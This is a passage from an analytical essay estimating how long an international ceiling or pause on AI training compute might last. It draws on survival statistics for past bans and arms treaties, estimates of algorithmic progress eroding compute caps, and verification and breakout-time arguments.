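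The DNA pause is also hard to classify, because the scientists who asked for it ended it once they had agreed on safety rules, which is how supporters of an AI ceiling hope theirs will end. Counting it as a failure makes pauses look more fragile than they are. The alternative is to treat it as censored after seven months, meaning that the pause had held until then and nobody knows how long it would have held otherwise. Censoring seems better for forecasting how long a ceiling could last if researchers still needed it. It lowers the worldwide rate only from 16 to 14 percent, since five real breaches remain.

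### Most of the failures came early

A constant rate of 16 percent a year fits the worldwide record badly. It predicts that about four of the seven bans would survive their first three years, but only the cloning ban did. It also gives any particular ban less than a 1 percent chance of lasting as long as the cloning ban has. In the first three years after adoption, six bans ended in 10.8 years of observation, a rate of 56 percent a year. None ended in the 26 years of observation after that. The legal count shows the same pattern, with two bans ending in the first 18 years of observation and none in the following 173.

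A survival curve does not assume a constant rate of failure. The standard way to calculate one, the Kaplan-Meier method, starts with all the bans in force and moves forward through the years since each began. Whenever a ban ends, the method multiplies the estimated share still in force by the fraction of bans under observation that did not end. A ban that has not ended yet drops out when its record stops, which leaves the curve level but means one fewer ban is counted at the next ending.

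| Years since adoption | Share still holding, legal count | Share still holding, worldwide count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86% (Biological Weapons Convention breached from the start) |
| 0.6 | 86% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 57% |
| 1.3 | 86% | 43% |
| 1.7 | 86% | 29% |
| 2.8 | 71% | 29% |
| 3.0 | 71% | 14% |
| 28.9 | 71% | 14%, and no data beyond this point |
| 63.3 | 71%, resting on one ban | |

The worldwide curve falls in steep steps, crossing one half after 15 months and reaching 14 percent within three years, and then stays flat. The legal curve takes two steps down and then stays level for six decades. It never reaches one half, so it has no median. Both plateaus are based on only seven cases. Five survivors out of seven are compatible with a true survival rate from 29 to 96 percent, and one out of seven is compatible with any rate up to 58 percent.

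The method is more useful when a case drops out before others end. If the DNA pause counts as censored at seven months, the worldwide curve does not step down then. The later endings still reduce it by the same fractions, so it ends at 17 percent instead of 14.

Failures can be concentrated in the early years even if no ban becomes stronger with age. Suppose that half of all new bans are fragile and fail at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year, while the other half are sturdy and fail at 1 percent. The average rate at the start is about 25 percent. After five years only 8 percent of the fragile bans remain, compared with 95 percent of the sturdy ones, so the average rate among the survivors is about 5 percent.

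The real record partly fits this pattern. The 1958 moratorium rested on statements by three governments and collapsed, while the 1963 treaty exempted the tests its parties most wanted and still stands. Nobody adopting an AI ceiling would know which type it was. Its supporters should expect the risk of failure to be highest in the first few years, above the average rate over a ban's whole life. If the ceiling survived those years while developers were able to exceed it, that would be good evidence that it was one of the sturdy ones.

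### What a clean record can prove

Dividing zero failures by any number of years gives a failure rate of zero and an infinite half-life, neither of which is plausible. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate instead. If a ban fails at a yearly rate λ, the chance of n years without a failure is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. So if the rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of going n years without a failure.

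For cloning, 3 divided by 28.9 is about 10 percent a year, so nearly three decades without a cloned child are compatible with a ban that had that chance of failing each year. Such a ban would have a half-life of less than seven years. The calculation assumes that someone could have broken the ban throughout that time.

The five bans that survived their first three years on the legal count give a tighter limit, because they have since lasted a combined 173 years without any of them ending. Their failure rate is probably below 1.7 percent a year, which means a half-life of at least 40 years. However, the two test ban treaties are not independent of each other, so the true limit is somewhat looser.

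### The treaty ceilings as a separate group

The ceilings on warships, missile defences and warheads have followed a different pattern. Nine have ended, after a total of 135 years on the legal count, which gives a failure rate of 6.7 percent a year and a half-life of ten years. Adding the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which has stood for 52 years, lowers the rate to 4.8 percent and raises the half-life to 14 years.

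| | Holding after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cases, legal, constant rate | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Seven cases, legal, survival curve | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Seven cases, worldwide, constant rate | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Seven cases, worldwide, survival curve | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Ten ceilings, legal, constant rate | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| Ten ceilings, legal, survival curve | 90% | 60% | 30% |

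None of the ten ceilings ended in its first three years, but after that they ended at a fairly steady rate. Expiry dates and notice periods explain much of this. Assuming a constant yearly rate of failure is misleading here too, but in the opposite direction, because it overstates the risk in the first five years and understates it after twenty. The ceilings are a fairly encouraging precedent for a five-year cap on training compute, such as the one Finke proposes, if the only question is whether it would last its full term. They are much less encouraging for a halt meant to last decades.

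The ten treaties also come from only two rivalries. The three naval treaties were among the same powers between the world wars, and the rest were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. If each group counts as one system of limits, the naval system lasted about 17 years, from 1922 until war broke out in 1939. The American and Russian system lasted nearly 54 years, from the missile agreements of 1972 until New START expired in February 2026, since at least one of its treaties was always in force. Governments replaced individual ceilings several times without giving up limits altogether. A forecaster interested in limits in general would therefore use the 17 and 54 years, while one interested in a specific numerical ceiling would use the lifetimes of the separate treaties.

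### Larger samples of agreements

The seven bans and ten ceilings are tiny samples, so it helps to compare them with larger ones. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks all 7,966 international agreements that the United States listed in its official series between 1982 and 2012. About 20 percent went out of force, and the average agreement was observed for 15.26 years. Dividing 20 percent by 15.26 years gives a rate of 1.3 percent a year, which implies a half-life of about 53 years.

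The agreements that ended had lasted only 7.3 years on average. Leaving out the censored cases, meaning the agreements still in force, would therefore give a failure rate of around 14 percent a year, ten times the real rate.

Nyarko's rate is close to the 1.0 percent for the seven bans on the legal count. Famous bans therefore seem to end in law at about the same rate as ordinary agreements, most of which concern matters such as taxation, extradition and military cooperation. This is only weak evidence that an AI ceiling would last, because an agreement to exchange tax records requires little of each side, whereas a ceiling would require governments to give up something they might badly want.

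The study's main purpose was to compare American treaties, which need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, with executive agreements, which need only the president's signature or an ordinary act of Congress. Nyarko used a Cox model, in which an agreement's hazard at age t is h₀(t) × e^(xβ). The baseline h₀(t) can rise or fall in any way as agreements age, so the model does not assume a constant rate. It assumes only that features x, such as being a treaty, multiply the hazard by a fixed factor.

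Treaties ended at roughly 30 percent of the rate of comparable executive agreements. A typical treaty made in 1982 had a 15 percent chance of breaking down by 2012, against 50 percent for an executive agreement. Assuming a constant yearly rate, that is about 0.5 percent a year for the treaty and 2.3 percent for the executive agreement. Nyarko recognises that the difference may come more from presidents' choices than from the legal form, because a president who means to keep a promise has more reason to go through the Senate.

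Unlike Nyarko, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that whether an agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success. The two findings are compatible because Nyarko measured how long agreements stayed in force, while Scharre and Lamberth asked whether states changed their behaviour.

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), and Lamberth, a former fellow there, listed 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They judged how well each attempt worked but did not give its duration. Three outcomes are unknown. Of the other 41, 12 failed, collapsed or were short-lived, and 29 (about 71 percent) worked at least in part. The longest success was the Tokugawa shogunate's restriction of firearms in Japan, which lasted about 250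 years under a single government that could enforce it.

Their verdicts are more generous than the worldwide count. They rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful with some exceptions, although its largest violator ran the biggest biological weapons programme in history. They judge agreements by the overall restraint produced, which is reasonable for weapons whose harm grows with the number of states that have them. That standard would be too lenient for an AI ceiling if one violation could be catastrophic.

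The list also includes several successes that, like the cloning ban, required the parties to give up little. Bans on putting weapons in Antarctica, on the Moon or on the seabed have all held, but Scharre and Lamberth note that bans on moving war into new domains succeeded only where the weapons would have had little military value. The entries most like an AI ceiling are the four that limited numbers or deployments, which covered navies, missile defences, conventional forces in Europe and strategic nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth marked the first three as short-lived or collapsed. They counted the fourth as a success in October 2022, but the last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons has since expired without a replacement.

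Budlong worked from a list of 48 arms control agreements proposed since 1945. Only 29 entered into force, and any estimate of how long agreements last leaves out the other 19, about four in ten.

Two of Budlong's rules show how much definitions can affect results. She classed agreements as short if they had lasted 24 years or less, including some still in force that were too new to have lasted longer. This treats censored cases as endings, and she acknowledges that it produced most of the cases that did not fit her model. She also counted an agreement as still in force if a later one absorbed or followed it. By that rule, the 2002 limit on deployed warheads lasted until New START expired, almost 24 years instead of almost nine.

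### A list of successes

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and held back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three investigated examples, all of them continuing when the group last edited the list in 2023:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate. The restraint dates from 1974, when the idea appeared, or from 2006, when a prominent scientist broke the taboo on discussing it. The estimated value of the technology by mid-century is 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year.
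- Nuclear power, in some countries. The starting dates are 1964, when an American plant was cancelled, 1987, when Italy held a referendum, and 2011, when Germany decided to close its reactors.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The restraint dates from 1974, when a US law created ethics review boards.

Some people who favour a pause on AI say history supports one of about 50 years. That figure probably comes from the several restrictions in this list that, like the Biological Weapons Convention, began in the early 1970s and have not formally ended. They are now about 50 years old, and if nothing changes they will reach 60 in the 2030s. For each restriction that still holds, 50 years is only a minimum, and the figure does not reflect those that failed sooner.

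The list can't supply a base rate in any case, because AI Impacts looked for successes. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work for technologies that someone had resisted. This is a good way to learn whether restraint is possible and how it comes about, but working out how often it lasts would also require cases where people gave in to the temptation.

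How long a restriction lasted also depends on what counts as the restricted act. If the geoengineering taboo covered research, it lasted 32 years, until a journal editor broke it in 2006. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the number of papers then increased more than twentyfold within two years. If the taboo covered only deployment, it still holds. On a strict worldwide count, the restriction on challenge trials never held, since researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018.

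The same post gives two reasons for caution. It was often unclear who would have profited from these technologies, so it is uncertain how strong the temptation to pursue them was. And if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, matching the success of the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough, because those restrictions are local and many countries went on building reactors.

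A better sample would start from technologies in general and find the pauses afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* did something like this, searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady trends that paused and then caught up quickly. This kind of search can find forgotten pauses, but each one still needs an explanation, since wars, costs and lost interest also interrupt progress.

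### How the cases came to be chosen

Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that historical memory exaggerates how often restraint fails. People remember new weapons and broken treaties better than weapons that nobody built. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Even when people remember an abandoned project, they often assume it could never have worked.

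Maas is probably right that this makes people too pessimistic about whether governments can hold back. It affects the failure rate of bans less, because most of his examples had no ban. A government that drops a weapon because it costs too much or duplicates another is acting in its own interest, without having to keep a promise while a rival is tempted to break one. Maas says the motives for restraint can be hard to tell apart, and he finds that concerns about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure drove it in only a few cases. Many of the abandoned projects also have no clear date when restraint began, so they cannot be used to calculate endings per year.

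The seven bans are famous, which biases the failure rate in an unknown direction because the missing cases include both quiet successes and forgotten failures. Nyarko's sample avoids this problem by including every agreement in the official series, but most of those agreements are very unlike an AI ceiling. No available sample is both large and closely comparable to an AI ceiling.

Secret breaches can only make the true rate higher than the estimate. If the Soviet programme had stayed hidden, the estimated worldwide rate would be 5.5 percent instead of 16. This matters most for activities that are easy to hide, and AI training could become one of them if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

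Finally, the cases influence one another. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and only 572 times that a single state left such a treaty while others stayed, which is fewer than one exit per hundred ratifications. Only 222 of those exits were the first from their treaty. One departure makes others more likely, so Schmidt analysed the first exits separately instead of treating all 572 as independent events.

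The seven bans are connected in similar ways. France, China and India each kept a test ban from holding worldwide for much the same reason, so their tests are not three independent failures. The organisers of the gene-editing summit knew how Asilomar had gone, so those two cases are not independent either. A forecaster might make the mistake of treating the parts of an AI ceiling as separate protections. A compute cap, an export control and a ban on certain research might each seem to have a low failure rate, but a breakdown in relations between the United States and China would probably end all three at once.

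## How a limit on training compute wears out without being broken

A cap on training compute can stop working while everyone obeys it. If the treaty stayed in force, every party complied and no outsider exceeded the limit, the cap would still count as intact in law, among the parties and worldwide. But Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a cap. Developers could eventually build the systems it was meant to prevent, and do so legally, much as naval designers built better warships within a fixed tonnage.

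### Why the limits count computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the number of training operations in advance. A large run also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make a similar case for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. They add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of.

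The draft treaty measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of existing models, because many of these are already public and no government could recall them.

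Scher and colleagues set their main limit slightly below the compute used to train strong models from August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They set it low partly to allow for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute. Better training data does the same, since a model needs fewer examples if they are well chosen. Faster chips make a training run at the limit cheaper, so more people can afford one and a secret run is easier to hide, even though the limit still allows the same number of operations.

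### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose that building a dangerous system today would take M times as much compute as the cap allows. M is the safety margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen by g^t. Developers use up the margin when g^t = M, which gives

t = ln M / ln g.

| Yearly gain (g) | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Margin needed for five years |
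|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 243× |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | about 7,800× |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | about 1 million× |

The time a cap lasts grows with the logarithm of its margin, so making the cap ten times stricter always adds the same number of years. Finke's proposed five-year cap would need a very large margin to remain effective for its full term, unless the parties adjusted it. A decades-long halt under a fixed cap looks hopeless at any of these rates.

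The margin starts to shrink when negotiators choose the limit, which may be long before the treaty takes effect. At 3× a year, two years of negotiation would use up a factor of nine, or nearly all of a tenfold margin. Nobody knows M either, because the scale at which training becomes dangerous is unknown, according to Scher and colleagues. We can therefore use the formula to calculate how fast a margin shrinks, but not how much is left.

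### Estimates of the yearly gain

The draft treaty's argument uses a figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training, the initial stage of training on large amounts of data, for models from 2012 to 2023. Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

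Two studies from December 2025 found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three of Meta's LLaMA families. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds on its own. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data, with a central estimate of 6× a year.

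Ho and colleagues' result depends heavily on which family they used. Two families imply 4× to 5× a year and the third implies 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. They also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. On the central estimates, a cap that everyone obeyed would slow progress by a little under half.

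MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line fell by 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement fell by 60×. The paper forecast a fall of about 20× over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

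In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, an author who worked on the original 3× estimate compares all these figures and guesses 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Epoch AI credits the MIRI estimate of about 20× a year to Scher, the draft treaty's first author, who was therefore expecting that rate only a month after the draft had assumed 3×.

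The newest figure, which is one of the lowest, comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. It describes this as a simple measure that leaves out the abilities a model shows after training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central yearly gain | Tenfold margin lasts |
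|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | 60× | 0.6 years |

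The estimates vary partly because companies seldom publish their training compute. Some of MIRI's trend lines therefore rest on a handful of models, and one of them implied a gain of 30,000× a year. The estimates also differ because the lower ones leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

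Another reason is distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model looks remarkably efficient because nobody counts the compute that went into the large one. Distillation helps a developer catch up with an existing model, but Epoch AI points out that it doesn't give access to capabilities beyond those of the larger model. For a human-level ceiling, the faster rates are therefore a better guide to how soon many small developers could match the best legal systems, and the slower rates to how soon anyone could surpass them. Surpassing them is what uses up the margin, so I would put more weight on 3× to 10× than on 60×.

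### Whether a halt would slow the algorithms too

All these rates come from years when companies were increasing their spending on AI. Supporters of a long halt can reply that algorithms would improve more slowly once money, chips and researchers moved elsewhere.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Combining their results with estimates from other papers, they found that these innovations made small models less than 100 times more efficient, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

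Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a more demanding one. They extrapolate that it was 352 times more efficient at the training budgets of 2023. Much of what looked like a stream of new ideas may therefore have been a few ideas that brought larger gains as companies spent more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. They add that researchers would also find it harder to discover such ideas, which can look unimpressive in small experiments.

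If a cap left only the gains that the study found at small scale, progress would be at most about 1.5× a year, and a tenfold margin would last at least five and a half years. But the study's largest experiments used around 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's cap. At the cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers have most of the benefits of scale, and an advance like the transformer could still bring a large gain. The study also ran no experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

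Economic research also gives some support to the reply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort because new ideas get harder to find. AI could break this pattern if better models sped up research enough to produce still better models. They roughly calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test results, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Progress should therefore slow without more people and computers, though Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution is growing.

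None of this is direct evidence of whether money and talent would leave. Under a human-level ceiling, companies could still sell very capable systems, and they would have good commercial reasons to keep paying researchers to make training cheaper. A stricter halt would probably drive away more money and talent.

Even a slowdown in gains would do little to extend a small margin. Suppose that gains start at 6× a year and that the number of doublings per year halves every two years. All future gains would then total about 176×, so a cap with a thousandfold margin would never wear out. A hundredfold margin would last 6.4 years, compared with 2.6 without the slowdown. A tenfold margin would last 1.7 years instead of 1.3, because developers would use it up before the slowdown had much effect.

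### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The parties could lower the cap as algorithms improve. If they cut it by a factor of s each year, the margin M lasts ln M / ln(g/s) years, or indefinitely if s is at least g. But they would have to guess g, the yearly gain from algorithms. If they scheduled a 3× cut each year, a tenfold margin would last 3.3 years if the true gain were 6×, but only 1.4 years if it were 16×.

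Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit, using a broad set of tests. The panel could lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one with less compute. They want regulators to be able to act quickly, and cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The tests would work only for improvements the panel could see, so a developer who kept a discovery secret would gain an advantage until someone else found it.

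Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. Either government could therefore get looser limits by refusing to agree.

Lowering the limit also means inspectors must monitor more computers. If the limit fell to a third of its level each year, the minimum size of monitored clusters would have to fall just as fast to keep the same assurance. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) unmonitored, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that threshold fell to a third each year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and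 which they consider morally undesirable.

This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. Governments would look for violations of the draft's research ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

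Research restrictions could also prevent sudden jumps in training efficiency, which can't be anticipated when scheduling cuts to the compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, while Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77× for the training budgets of 2017. A 77× gain would use up a tenfold margin at once.

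Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and doing so would put thousands of scientists under surveillance. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce, since anyone could run experiments below 10^22 FLOP without approval. A new method can fit in a short document, which nobody could retract once it was published. Small experiments might miss ideas that only work at scale, which would help inspectors, but other approaches to AI might need far less compute than current ones.

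### Limiting capability, or the time a violator would need

A limit on capability would not wear out in this way, because it would apply however little compute a system had used. But inspectors can test a system only after someone has trained it, when a dangerous system may already exist. They would also need access to models from every developer, including those too small to attract attention. Tests are imprecise and cannot cover unknown dangers, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them only to adjust the compute limit, with a substantial safety margin. The draft treaty uses capability as a second check. Its technical body could examine copies of a model during an approved training run and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

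Another approach is to base the limit on breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to something dangerous. Negotiators did this in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In an AI agreement, negotiators would set the limit low enough for other governments to detect a violation and stop it in time. They could also trade one restriction for another, for instance by allowing stronger models if each country had fewer chips.

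The existing stock of chips makes a long breakout time hard to achieve. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so 10^24 would take them about two years. A government that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could in theory perform 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Real training is less efficient, and a dangerous system may need much more compute, but a country that openly broke the treaty would not need to build anything first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on inspections and on governments' willingness to intervene.

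Breakout time also shrinks as algorithms improve. If it depends mainly on one large training run, algorithms that improve 3× a year would take one year to cut it from three years to one, and algorithms that improve 6× a year would take about seven months. Permitted AI systems could shorten it further by helping with the research. To keep breakout time constant, governments would have to remove chips or withdraw models that people were already using. They would also have to agree on how long a violator would need, which is much harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb, because inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium but have no comparable measure of how close a laboratory is to superintelligence.

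## What made bans last, and whether AI meets those conditions

Negotiators can keep lowering a compute cap as algorithms improve, but only while the governments behind it still want a ceiling. Some past bans kept government support for decades, and others lost it within months. A forecaster who knows why can adjust the historical failure rate of bans to fit AI.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the success of arms control by how much states want it and how practical it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the balance of power. Whether a limit is practical depends on how clear it is, whether states can keep to it and check on each other, and how many have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most. Most states have given up using chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons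 cause far more suffering, but the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else is as useful.

The earlier cases include laboratory techniques as well as weapons, so the table uses a slightly different list of conditions, which also includes whether a substitute existed. Scharre and Lamberth do not treat this as a separate condition, but they cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that a weapon is hard to ban if it is the only way to achieve something.

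| Case | Value of the forbidden thing | Could others detect a breach? | Who had to agree | Substitute | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | A few months' lead | Hardly, but the field was small | A small group of biologists | Other gene-joining work | Feared, not seen | Kept for 7 months |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | High | Yes, except small underground tests | Three states, with France outside | Building proven designs | Fallout | Broken after 2 years 10 months |
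| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Low, with underground tests exempt | Yes | Three states at first | Underground tests | Fallout | Parties still comply |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High for the Soviet Union | No | Every state | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Disease | Breached from the start |
| Cloning bans | Very low | Poorly | Any fertility clinic | IVF and donors | Dead or sick infants | No known breach |
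| Heritable editing rules | Low so far | Poorly | Any clinic with an editing laboratory | Choosing among embryos | Sick children | Breached within 3 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | High | Numbers of ships yes, weights no | Five states | Cruisers | Mostly the cost | Ended after nearly 15 years |
| ABM Treaty | Low until about 2001 | Yes, by satellite | Two states | More offensive missiles | Hard to picture | Ended after 30 years |
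| Human-level AI ceiling | Very high | Large data centres yes, research no | Two states at first, more later | AI up to the ceiling | Some, since 2026 | No state has adopted one |

These ratings are rough judgements made with knowledge of how each case turned out, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would have at the time.

### What the forbidden thing is worth

The value to the parties of what they gave up separates the lasting bans from the others better than any other column in the table. The 1958 moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention and the naval treaty each included a state that badly wanted what it had given up. A party broke the moratorium after about three years, the convention almost immediately, and the naval treaty after about seven years. Under the two test ban treaties and the Council of Europe's cloning protocol, the parties gave up little that they still wanted,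 and nobody has proved a deliberate breach by any of them in a combined 122 years. This value can also change during a ban, as the value of a small missile defence did for the United States under the ABM Treaty.

How easily violations could be detected explains less about which bans lasted. The Soviet Union openly ended the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, and bans on human cloning have held even though a clinic could probably hide a birth.

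The value of the banned technology looks like a bigger obstacle to an AI ceiling than to any of the past bans. Companies and armies would both want systems that outperform skilled humans, and it is hard to see when they would have enough capability. By contrast, a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from a bigger nuclear bomb. Companies also did not sell warheads to the public, but they earn money from AI in programming, medicine and many other fields.

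Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives four reasons why waiting until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people would make a pause harder. The most straightforward is that AI would by then be worth so much money that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would fight a pause. Recombinant DNA research fits this argument, since biologists kept to their pause but some broke the later rules once there was money to be made.

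Dickens also doubts that careful companies would stop in time. Some people want these companies to stay in front and stop only at the last moment, when AI can help most with safety. But a company that paused alone would be certain to lose profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, while the danger of continuing would be uncertain. The company would therefore face strong pressure to believe that continuing was safe.

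Dickens also expects human-level AI to change the economy and society so much that plans made beforehand may no longer work. This seems the weakest of the four reasons, since upheaval can also help a ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Supporters of a long pause reply that valuable technologies have stalled before. In the 1970s nuclear power looked like the energy source of the future, but American regulation made new plants uneconomic, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Reactor research slowed in other countries too. Supporters say this is because most innovation in a field happens in a few places that are hard to recreate, and countries that break international rules seldom attract it. They also think it is easier to stop people inventing something than to stop them copying it. They add that officials cannot easily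 tell a promise of enormous wealth from hype, so the temptation to break a pause may be weaker than economic models suggest.

The comparison with nuclear power leaves out that power companies could burn coal and gas instead, and that a country without reactors did not fall behind its rivals militarily. The argument about hype works best before AI reaches human level, because officials would have much less reason to doubt what stronger systems could do once companies everywhere were using human-level ones. This reply therefore supports an early pause better than a human-level ceiling, which is close to Dickens's own view.

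### Whether others could check

Dickens's remaining reason is that AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up research on stronger AI. It might speed up capability research more, because capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. If one person with the latest model could do what once took a team of PhDs, governments would find secret research much harder to catch.

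Inspectors could look for such research, but inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own government win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they won't reach a deal if no level of inspection satisfies both. The paper finds the usual explanation for the rarity of such deals, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

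Their best example comes from the years between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaty needed no inspectors. But a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on air forces. Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop trusting its promise of help against Germany if the French found out.

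Coe and Vaynman give the same explanation for Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Americans took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

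When no inspectors are involved, Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition under which a state that could cheat will keep its promise. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period.
- τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the deal is worth to both sides together, compared with its collapse.
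- G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it through cheating. Successful cheating also ends the deal, because the model assumes that a new weapon cannot stay hidden. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. If that cost is negligible, the deal holds only if the prize is at most [λ + τ(1 − λ)]/λ times S. The table shows this limit for some invented probabilities.

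| | Rival notices 20% of efforts | Rival notices 90% of efforts |
|---|---|---|
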